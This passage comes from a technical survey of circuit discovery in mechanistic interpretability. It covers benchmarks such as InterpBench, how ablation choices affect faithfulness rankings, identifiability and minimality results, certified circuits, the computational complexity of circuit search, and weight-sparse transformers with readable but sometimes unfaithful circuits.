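Squeezing the compiled networks' residual streams into fewer dimensions was meant to make them more realistic by forcing features to overlap. The X-Proportion network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed network for sorting numbers was also almost perfectly accurate, but its internal vectors no longer matched the original's. Their average similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The compressed network seemed to store each number's target position as a single quantity, whereas the original had a separate dimension for each possible position. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly and was no longer a fully reliable answer key.

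### Networks trained to contain a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to combine realistic weights with known circuits in *InterpBench*, a benchmark of 86 small transformers. The intended circuit comes from a compiled program in 85 of them and is a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit in the other.

They started from an existing method called interchange intervention training, which assigns each step of a program to a part of the network. Training replaces a step's value on one input with its value on another, and makes the same swap in the assigned part of the network. For X-Proportion, we could run the program on x, a, c, x but insert the marks from a, x, a, a, which are 0, 1, 0, 0. The program then outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. Training pushes the network to give the same output on x, a, c, x when the assigned part takes the value it computes on a, x, a, a.

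This method does not constrain the nodes outside the intended circuit. In an example adapted from Gupta and colleagues, the program computes 3x + 2, and the network sums the outputs of three nodes. The circuit's only node outputs 3x + 2, while the other two nodes output x and −x. Because those two outputs cancel out, the network is always right and passes every swap on the circuit's node. But swapping either of the other nodes alone changes the answer, so the network's output also depends on nodes outside the circuit.

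Gupta and colleagues therefore penalized any change in the output when they swapped a part outside the circuit. They trained the networks until swaps inside the circuit always had the intended effect and swaps outside it never changed the answer on the validation data. The resulting weights looked much more like those of ordinary trained networks than compiled weights do.

The results still depend on the type of ablation. Only the circuit's nodes affected the output under resampling and mean ablation, but some outside nodes also did under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may be "not entirely true". A likely reason for the outside nodes' effect is that the penalty allows parts outside the circuit to contribute a constant value, which only zero ablation removes.

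In a comparison of five search methods on 16 of the networks, ACDC did clearly better than the node-based version of subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although earlier tests on a handful of circuits had not shown a clear difference between the two. EAP-IG did not differ significantly from ACDC, an edge-based version of subnetwork probing (Edge-SP) came close behind, and EAP did poorly.

Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on such small networks will not be faithful on large language models. I am not sure this follows for EAP, which depends on gradients. They found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained them until no errors remained, so EAP's failure may be partly a result of the training. Success on the benchmark is not conclusive either, because each network performs a single task, while a language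 model performs a great many with the same components.

Conmy and colleagues also tested search methods on networks known to have no circuit to find. They searched for the mechanism that completes repeated sequences, both in a trained network and in versions of it with scrambled weights. Every method matched the trained network much better than the scrambled ones. But subnetwork probing and head importance scoring also made progress on the scrambled networks when they used zero ablation, which suggests that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

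### Circuits found by people as an answer key

To test a method on a real language model, researchers usually compare its results with a circuit that people have already found. *S³martCirc* (2026), for example, counts how many nodes of the indirect-object circuit each method recovers when it can select 50 to 200 nodes. It calls the human-found circuit "ground-truth" and treats high recovery as evidence that a method's other circuits are credible.

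The circuits used in these tests are known only approximately. Conmy and colleagues point out that the researchers who found them probably included unnecessary edges and missed important ones. The published descriptions are also open to interpretation. To get a list of edges for the indirect-object circuit, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the next, which gave 1,041 edges. For the greater-than circuit, they left out many of the early connections that the original researchers had included, because these would have made up more than half the edges.

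The docstring circuit most clearly shows the problem with scoring a method by how well it recovers a known circuit. The 37-edge reference version had an average logit difference of −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average it preferred a wrong answer. A 258-edge circuit found by ACDC scored 0.58. A recovery score would penalise ACDC for most of the edges that made its circuit better.

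A method can also score badly because it has found an equally good alternative to the reference circuit. In the OR network from earlier, a search that returned {B} would recover none of the reference circuit {A}. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that repeated searches in trained models similarly seem to sample from a set of equally valid subgraphs. The edges common to most of these circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Checking whether a search recovers these common edges is therefore more informative than checking whether it reproduces one particular circuit.

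### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Known circuits can also be used to test the scores themselves. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two equally sized circuits scores higher on faithfulness. They started from 14 reference circuits. Four were ones people had found in language models for the indirect-object, greater-than, docstring and three-letter-acronym tasks, and the other ten came from InterpBench.

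Even the known circuits needed some reconstruction. InterpBench defines its circuits by nodes, and keeping only the edges listed between them can lose part of what the nodes do. Geng and colleagues therefore kept every outgoing edge of each node, which in one case increased the number of edges from 30 to 587.

They gave each circuit two scores:

- Faithfulness, F, is the negative KL divergence between the full model's probabilities and the circuit's on 100 validation prompts. Higher is better.
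- Held-out behaviour, Q, is the percentage of answers on 100 other prompts for which the circuit agrees with the full model, mistakes included. For greater-than, it is the percentage of valid answers instead.

They always measured Q with resampling, but measured F with resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation in turn. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with the higher F had the lower Q.

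To keep search methods out of the comparison, they first made new circuits by editing the reference circuits. Each edit replaced between one component and 75% of the circuit with the same number of components from outside it. Under resampling, ranking by faithfulness put between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits in the wrong order on the four language-model tasks, and between 0.7% and 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks.

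Zero ablation did much worse on some tasks. For greater-than, it misranked 53.4% of pairs, slightly worse than chance, with an average loss of about 26 percentage points of Q in those pairs. On one InterpBench task, it scored an edited circuit higher than the known one in 129 of 180 comparisons, with an average loss of 61 points. This was partly predictable, since zero ablation also disrupts constant contributions from outside the InterpBench circuits, while Q uses resampling.

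Geng and colleagues then ran four search methods 30 times on each task and cut every resulting circuit to the size of the reference circuit. The table shows the percentage of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks, comparing only circuits from the same method. Brackets show the average loss of Q in those pairs, in percentage points.

| Method | F with resampling | F with mean ablation | F with zero ablation |
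|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The percentages alone often overstate the problem. EAP-IG has the highest rate under resampling, but its misranked circuits differed by only about one point on average, and even a good score will often misrank two circuits that are nearly equal. The size of the losses matters more, and the largest is 11.75 points, for Edge-SP under zero ablation. Edge-SP's circuits also varied in quality. On the acronym task they agreed with the model only 33% of the time on average, compared with at least 83% for the other methods, so choosing the wrong circuit could lead to a larger loss.

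The experiment with edited circuits shows the same pattern. On the language-model tasks, fewer than 1% of all pairs were misranked with a loss of at least five points under resampling, compared with about 21% under zero ablation. This is good evidence against using zero ablation to choose between circuits that have to work under resampling, but the evidence against resampling is weaker.

It is also debatable whether the circuit with the lower Q is always worse. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.52 and "John" 0.48. One circuit gives 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives 0.90 and 0.10. The KL divergence from the model is about 0.002 for the first circuit and 0.47 for the second, so the first is much more faithful. The second has the higher Q, because it gives the same answer as the model. Many people would consider the first circuit better. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that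 the two measures can differ in this way, and that a circuit can match a model's answers without using its mechanism. Their results therefore concern behaviour, although the paper's title refers to mechanisms.

Switching to another faithfulness score did not solve the problem either. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits on the language-model tasks, KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all gave a better score to the circuit with the lower Q. In 144 of these, its Q was lower by at least five points.

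The reference circuits were not always the best. The reference circuit for the docstring task matched the full model on 34% of answers, while Edge-SP's circuits of the same size averaged 37%. Scored by how much of the reference they recovered, Edge-SP's circuits would have counted as partial failures.

### Putting back some of the missing signals

Geng and colleagues attribute many of the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so a circuit may score well because it performs well with the substitute values, not because it works the way the full model does.

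To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs of circuits in which the error appeared on both the validation and held-out prompts and lowered Q by at least half a point. For each pair, they restored the full model's signals on a random selection of edges outside the circuits and recalculated faithfulness, trying up to 50 selections to find one that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. They found one for 96 of the 100 pairs.

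Some of these corrections restored most of the outside signals, which brings both circuits close to the full model anyway, so the small corrections are more convincing. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough, typically 17 edges leading into a single node.

The correction is not yet a better faithfulness score, because the search for it relied on knowing which circuit had the higher Q. A usable score would have to work without that knowledge and leave correct rankings unchanged. Restoring signals may also give a circuit information it could not compute itself, which is why Geng and colleagues present the method only as a diagnostic. They suggest that future searches identify the outside signals a circuit depends on and test whether the components that produce them belong in the circuit. Adding those components would make some circuits larger, leaving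 people more to interpret.

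## What can be proved about the criteria

Better methods might fix unstable searches and misranked circuits. Proofs and exhaustive searches of tiny networks can show which of these problems would remain even with perfect methods. They address whether the criteria single out one explanation, what "minimal" can mean, and whether any efficient algorithm can find the circuits researchers want. Most of the results concern very small networks or worst cases, so how far they apply depends on their assumptions.

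### Whether the explanation is unique

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations are identifiable for MLPs that computed simple logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and check every candidate explanation.

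The first of the two strategies they tried was to find a circuit and then explain it, as Wang and colleagues did for gift sentences. For XOR, 85 circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid readings, or logical descriptions of what its neurons compute, which makes about 45,500 combinations of a circuit and a reading.

The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for where the network carries it out, as Mueller and colleagues did for addition. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues found 159 valid ways to map two candidate algorithms onto the XOR network. The ambiguity grew with network size and also appeared in a network trained on images of handwritten digits.

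Some of these explanations may differ very little. Suppose a neuron is active whenever at least one input is 1. It is an OR gate if activity means "true" and a NOR gate if activity means "false", with the description of the next gate changing to compensate. Readings that differ only in this way lead to the same predictions. The differences between the 85 circuits are harder to dismiss because the circuits contain different neurons or connections, although many of them may overlap.

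*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines the problem more generally. It treats an explanation as a simplified model for answering questions about a network, such as what the output will be if someone disables a certain head. Researchers have to choose which questions count, which explanations to allow and how to measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

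where D measures how far apart two answers are. The task is identifiable if exactly one of the allowed explanations has the lowest error. The usual faithfulness test is a special case that asks only what the network outputs when nobody interferes with it.

The paper applies this definition to the earlier network that copies X to A and B and outputs A OR B. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have zero error, and preferring the smallest leaves {A} and {B} tied. Another preference can break this tie only if it distinguishes A from B, since swapping the two leaves the network unchanged. Testing more inputs doesn't break the tie either, because all three circuits agree with the network on every input.

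Intervening on single components does break the tie. If X is 0 and someone forces A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0 because it leaves out A. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way. Only {A, B} predicts the output correctly in every case, so the larger circuit is now the unique explanation.

In this example {A, B} is also the whole network, which can't fail a test of this kind. Minimality can still be useful once the interventions have ruled out circuits missing a component that affects the output. Suppose the network had a third component, C, which also copied X but had no effect on the output. Then {A, B} and {A, B, C} would both pass every test, and choosing the smaller circuit would rightly exclude C.

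When at least one explanation answers every question exactly, adding questions can reduce the number of such explanations but not increase it. Choosing which questions to add is harder in a large network than in the OR network, where it is obvious which interventions will distinguish the candidates, because a backup in a large network may work only under certain conditions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the choice of interventions for large networks as an open problem.

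The paper's title refers to a study from 2009 in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The equivalent check for a neural network is to apply the same method to copies with random weights. If k out of B random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

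p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If all 20 random copies score worse, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper demonstrates this with probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal vectors. Probes on BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance at every layer. But they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT at any layer. This check can expose an explanation that almost any network would yield, but it can't be used to choose between {A} and {B}, which describe the same network equally well.

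### Whether it needs to be unique

One reply is that several valid explanations may be acceptable. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. They consider having several explanations a more serious problem if explanations are supposed to help people understand the network.

The pragmatic reply works as long as the competing explanations lead to the same answer to whatever people want to know. {A} and {B} are equally good for predicting the OR network's output, but neither is enough to work out how to switch the behaviour off.

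*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view, but asks researchers to state their questions first. Which explanations answer those questions best is then a matter of fact. If several tie, researchers should report all of them, for example by saying that either pathway is enough. Researchers can still choose questions that favour the explanation they like, but readers can at least see the choice.

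Some researchers hold the opposite view, that a network implements one true algorithm and interpretability should find it. The paper points out that this view depends even more on identifiability, because the evidence has to single out that algorithm. Preferring the simplest candidate may help, but two candidates can be equally simple, as {A} and {B} are.

### Four grades of minimality

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Hadad, Katz and Bassan, distinguishes four grades of minimality. Its toy network, mentioned earlier, has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. Six components feed into the output:

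- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The network outputs v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃ ⊕ v₄ ⊕ v₅ ⊕ v₆, where ⊕ means XOR. Anything XORed with itself gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅. That leaves v₁, and the output is always x₂. Leaving a component out of a circuit is equivalent to setting it to 0. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs, and 16 of the 64 possible circuits do.

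| Grade | What a faithful circuit must satisfy | Circuits that qualify | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks it | 16 | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | 8 | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | 5 | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | 1 | {v₁} |

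Quasi-minimality excludes very little. Even the whole network qualifies, because removing v₁ changes its output. Local minimality excludes any circuit containing v₆, which does nothing, but allows {v₁, v₂, v₃}, where v₂ and v₃ only cancel each other out. Subset-minimality excludes that circuit too, because v₂ and v₃ can be removed together.

Subset-minimal circuits can still suggest different algorithms. The circuit {v₁} passes x₂ straight to the output, while {v₂, v₄} combines x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₂, which cancels x₁ and leaves x₂. Only the first is cardinally minimal, but a network can have more than one cardinally minimal circuit, as the OR network does with {A} and {B}.

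A search can also get stuck at a circuit that is larger than necessary. Suppose a search starts with all six components and deletes any component whose removal leaves the output correct. It can delete v₆, but deleting any other single component breaks the circuit. The search therefore stops at five components, whatever order it tests them in, even though one would be enough. ACDC deletes edges in much the same way. Hadad, Katz and Bassan prove that repeating such a search until it can delete nothing more always gives a locally minimal circuit, but not necessarily a subset-minimal one.

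A greedy search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Faithfulness is not monotonic in the toy network, since {v₁} is faithful and {v₁, v₂} is not. It can also fail to be monotonic for the indirect-object circuit. With a tolerance of 0.2 on the logit difference, the naive circuit of 13 heads is faithful, but the 26-head circuit that contains it is not.

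Hadad, Katz and Bassan found a stricter kind of faithfulness that is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit cannot make it unfaithful. The circuit must stay close to the full model for every input in a continuous region, whatever values the components outside it take from inputs in that region or a larger one. The permitted values must include mixtures from different inputs. Adding a component to the circuit then replaces an arbitrary permitted value with a particular one, and the circuit already works with all permitted values.

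Monotonic faithfulness also makes it possible to find the smallest circuit without trying every subset. A blocking set is a group of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The smallest set that includes at least one component from every blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit. In the OR network, the only blocking set is {A, B}, so either component is enough. If the output were A AND B, then {A} and {B} would each be a blocking set, and the circuit would need both components.

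Finding every blocking set may take too long, but even some of them give a lower limit on the size of a faithful circuit. In the experiments of Hadad, Katz and Bassan, a greedy search found some circuits of exactly this minimum size, which proves that no smaller circuit could have been faithful.

### Circuits with a guarantee

Faithfulness scores normally come from a sample of inputs, so a circuit may fail on untested ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan instead used verification software, which can prove that a statement holds for every input in a region. They fed the same input to the circuit and the full model, and used the verifier to check that the two outputs never differed by more than a set tolerance. Their search deleted a part only when this proof succeeded.

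They tested the method on four small vision models. In the model for handwritten digits, the nodes were single neurons. The other three models used convolutional filters as nodes, which detect local patterns in an image. The regions consisted of small changes to particular images. For comparison, they ran the same search with sampled inputs and checked whether the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

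| Model's task | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Size of certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

All the certified circuits held throughout the region, which the search guarantees. This guarantee made the circuits only 2% to 26% larger. The main drawback was that the certified searches took between 3 and 50 minutes, while the sampled ones took less than a second on average.

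A second experiment varied the ablation values instead of the input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan used zero or mean ablation to find circuits, then checked whether each circuit stayed faithful for every value the components outside it could take within a region. Between 33% and 63% of these circuits did, while certified circuits of about the same size always did. This supports earlier evidence that a faithfulness score depends on the ablation value, and shows that a search can sometimes remove that dependence.

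The guarantees cover only the circuit's outputs, and only in small regions around particular images. Verification does not yet scale to the largest models. A certified circuit may still be one of several, and the proof doesn't show that anyone can understand the circuit.

### Whether an efficient search exists

GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, too many for any search to try them all. A clever algorithm might find circuits without an exhaustive search. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether such an algorithm could exist for MLPs, using single neurons as nodes.

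Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If any NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm, then so does every problem in NP, which means P = NP. An NP-complete problem is NP-hard and belongs to NP.

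| Question about an MLP | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Which circuit of limited size gives the model's answer on one input? | NP-complete |
| Which circuit of limited size gives the model's answer on every input? | Complete for a class above NP |
| Which small set of neurons changes the answer on one input when ablated? | NP-complete |
| Which small set of neurons overlaps every circuit that is enough for the behaviour? | NP-hard |
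| Which circuit is quasi-minimal on one input? | Efficient |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | Efficient |

Even approximating the smallest faithful circuit is hard. Adolfi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one as close to the smallest as desired. They also show that no efficient randomised algorithm can solve the problem reliably. These results rest on standard but unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

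The difficulty also persists in shallow networks and for small circuits, under a further assumption. Some hard problems become manageable when one quantity, such as the depth of the network, stays small. Complexity theorists call them fixed-parameter tractable. Adolfi and colleagues show that many circuit problems are W[1]-hard for depth, circuit size and several other quantities. If W[1] contains any problem that is not fixed-parameter tractable, then these circuit problems are not fixed-parameter tractable for those quantities either. Nobody has proved that W[1] contains such a problem, but the NP-hardness results do not depend on this assumption.

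Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find because a circuit only needs to give the right answer and have at least one neuron whose deletion makes the answer wrong. If we delete a network's neurons one at a time in a fixed order, the network gives the right answer at the start and, provided that the empty circuit fails, the wrong answer at the end. So some deletion must turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the circuit just before that deletion is quasi-minimal.

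A binary search can find a point where removing one more neuron changes the circuit's output from right to wrong. It tests the halfway mark, then the middle of whichever half contains such a change, and so on. For 1,000 neurons this takes about ten tests. The resulting circuit includes one neuron that it needs, but most of the others may be unnecessary.

Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain ACDC's mixed record. ACDC is an efficient algorithm, so it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain why its circuits can be useful and still contain superfluous parts. Some circuits may also look faithful in tests and fail elsewhere because a search can more easily match a few known inputs than all possible ones.

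Worst-case results do not show that the circuits in any particular model are hard to find, because training might produce networks with a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, although they think the experimental evidence so far is against it. An efficient search may often find a small circuit, but without a lower limit on circuit size, like the one from blocking sets, researchers can't tell how close it is to the smallest.

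Some restricted questions are more manageable. Checking whether a model keeps its answer when any k neurons from a chosen set fail is hard in general, but a set of ten neurons has only 1,024 subsets to test. Researchers can also translate the NP-complete problems into logical satisfiability problems, which existing software often handles well. It is still unknown whether an efficient algorithm can find a subset-minimal circuit on one input when the circuit can be any size.

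### Interpretation as abstraction

The results so far concern which subgraph to choose. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) formally defines what it means to interpret one. It treats a circuit as a causal model, which is a set of variables and rules for computing each variable from earlier ones. An interpretation is another causal model, together with a map from the circuit's variables to that model's variables.

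The map must preserve cause and effect, meaning that changing the circuit and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the interpretation. The interpretation's output must also stay within some error η of the circuit's output.

For gift sentences, the interpretation could be the three-step algorithm. Its variable for the repeated name would correspond to signals from several attention heads. According to the algorithm, changing those signals to indicate Mary instead of John should change the output to John. Wang and colleagues tested something close to this when they reversed the signals from the S-Inhibition Heads.

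By this definition, every circuit is an interpretation of itself, because mapping each variable to itself preserves every causal relationship and gives an error of zero. Sun and Toneva call this the trivial interpretation and note that it is not very useful. A model whose only variable is the network's output also has zero error, but it doesn't explain how the network produces that output. Since both are perfectly faithful, faithfulness alone cannot define understanding.

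Sun and Toneva propose a measure, interpretive compression, that separates these extremes. Many circuits with the same architecture but different weights can share an interpretation A, and they call these circuits its implementations. The compression of A is the greatest distance between any two of them:

κ(A) = largest d(F, F′) over all implementations F and F′ of A,

where d measures how much the circuits' internal values differ. If a circuit is its own interpretation and only one map is allowed, it has no other implementation, so κ is 0. For the single-variable model with no limits on the map, every circuit with the right output is an implementation, and κ is as large as it can be. A useful interpretation presumably falls somewhere in between, but the formula doesn't say where.

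The limits on the map matter because a flexible enough map can make almost any algorithm fit the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a proof that existing methods of this kind can produce explanations even for random networks. A successful match is therefore stronger evidence when the map is simple.

Sun and Toneva also use their account to test whether two models solve a task in the same way, without having to identify the method. In their account, two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. To estimate equivalence, they create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, and check whether variants of the same model have more similar internal vectors than variants of different models. The score is close to 1 if the test can't distinguish the two models and close to 0 if they are easy to tell apart.

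The method was first tested on networks with known algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. There were six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

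On gift sentences, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored an average of 0.13 when compared with each other, against 0.73 and 0.92 for comparisons within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. If the method is reliable, people could interpret a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that works in the same way. But to use the method, researchers must know which components lie outside the circuit, so they still have to find a circuit in both models first.

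Sun and Toneva describe interpretations as human-understandable, but their formal definition includes only the causal map and the size of the error. By that definition, two models can share an interpretation that nobody can understand.

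## Models trained to have readable circuits

Ordinary training rewards a network for predicting well, whether or not anyone can understand how it does so. Researchers can change the training to make the network's circuits simpler, instead of searching harder for readable circuits in an ordinarily trained network.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with nearly all weights set to zero, so that each neuron would have only a few connections to explain. They also hoped to reduce superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them, because spreading a feature over many neurons takes many connections.

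### One weight in a thousand

The models learned to predict Python code. After each training step, Gao and colleagues kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until the sparsest models had about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero at once.

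They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The nodes of their circuits are much smaller than attention heads. A node is a single neuron, a single number in a head's query, key or value, or a component's read from or write to one channel (one number in the residual stream). An edge is a single nonzero weight.

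To find a circuit, they gave every node a mask that either keeps it or replaces it with its average over the training text. They adjusted the masks to minimise

task loss + k × (number of nodes kept),

where k sets the penalty for each node. The task loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability of the right answer. They usually pruned to a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86%. Unlike the scores in Edge Pruning and ACDC, this loss rewards a circuit for right answers, not for matching the full model.

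Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. The circuits were sufficient for the tasks, since they reached the target loss with every other node fixed at its average activation. They were also necessary, because ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance.

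### Closing a string with twelve nodes

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe completely:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP read the token that opens the string. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records which kind it was.
2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key. The head's query is always positive, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
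3. The head copies the other neuron's value to the last position, where its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions of the nodes by patching activations. They also replaced the query with a constant throughout the training text, which barely changed the model's loss.

The circuit's four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. In a dense model with 2,048 channels, a common width in these experiments, a single MLP neuron would have 4,096 edges. Someone could therefore conceivably trace the sparse circuit by following its connections, without first choosing a task. Only some of the nodes kept the same meaning throughout the training text.

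### Counting brackets, and a failure on long lists

A second task is to close a list of numbers with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. One attention head in the circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, rather than counting brackets exactly. Another head makes the model predict two brackets if this estimate exceeds a threshold.

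An average shrinks as the text gets longer. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and each open bracket counts as 1. A nested list with two open brackets among ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. With the same two brackets among 40 tokens, the average is 0.05, and the model should wrongly close only one. (These numbers are invented.)

Gao and colleagues tested this on the whole model, without pruning, and it did fail on long lists. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list. Dense models of similar ability also made these mistakes, which suggests that the weakness is not limited to sparse networks.

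The explanation correctly predicted that the intact model would make a specific mistake on prompts unlike those used to find the circuit, which is stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score. The prediction is also less obvious than the one Wang and colleagues made about repeated names, since few people would guess that a longer list makes a model get the nesting depth wrong.

The bracket circuit took more manual work than the string circuit. Gao and colleagues removed some components that seemed redundant and strengthened others to compensate. They warn that this can hide superposition, but their checks suggested it was harmless here. Their short description of the circuit also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, was only partly interpretable.

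They chose tasks that looked simple and spent about a day on each of the three circuits. They measured interpretability on all 20 tasks, mainly by the number of edges, but acknowledge that this does not fully capture what people mean by the word.

### What readability costs

Setting more weights to zero, with the total number of weights fixed, made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. However, Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

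Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The chips that train neural networks are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, so zeros scattered through a matrix save them little work. Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues do not expect it to close, and they consider training the most capable models this way infeasible. Gao explains that weight sparsity guarantees sparse interactions between nodes, but at a "terrible cost", in a separate post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

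Later work has used larger networks with less extreme sparsity. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains models with about 416 million weights to predict steps in computer-checked proofs, setting up to 90% of the weights to zero. At 90%, about 42 million nonzero weights remain, roughly the scale at which Gao and colleagues ran into difficulty.

A model with many zero weights does not necessarily have simple circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing weights from vision transformers after training made their circuits larger on average. Whether zero weights simplify circuits seems to depend on when and how the weights become zero.

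### Readable circuits that misdescribe the model

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tests whether such circuits describe what the model really does. Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" after a name, telling questions from statements, and a version of indirect object identification. In the third task, a prompt such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" should be continued with "him".

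Gao and colleagues' main result mostly held up. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on the two pronoun tasks, but only two did on the question task, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori then found four signs that they were unfaithful.

One test used a nonsense task, in which the right next word after "when leo went to the woods," was "is", and the right word when the name was female was "when". Pruning the model left a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task needed only about 10 nodes, but 30 is still a small circuit for a behaviour that nobody had trained into the model.

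This result is possible because Gao's loss rewards the answers specified by the task, so pruning can select parts of a network that together do something the full network does not. A search that tried to match the full model would favor a circuit that outputs "when" only if the model did so too. The nonsense task is therefore a good test of the pruning method, but the result doesn't mean that the circuits for sensible tasks are wrong.

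On the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she", an important attention head in the full model attended strongly to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the same head attended equally to every word. It still worked because pruning had kept only value nodes that respond to names and almost nothing else. Someone reading the circuit would wrongly conclude that the head gathers information from every word in the full model.

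Some nodes also played different roles in the circuit and the full model. In one circuit, a node was negative for female names and near zero otherwise, but in the full model it was positive for male names. Another node separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. Drori, like most people who study circuits, had described the nodes from their activity in the pruned model, so the descriptions could be correct for the circuit but wrong for the full model.

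### Two rules that agree on the training prompts

Drori's last test used prompts where the two people had opposite genders, such as Leo and Mia. Two rules give the right pronoun on all of them:

- Use the gender of the first person named.
- Use the opposite gender to the second person named.

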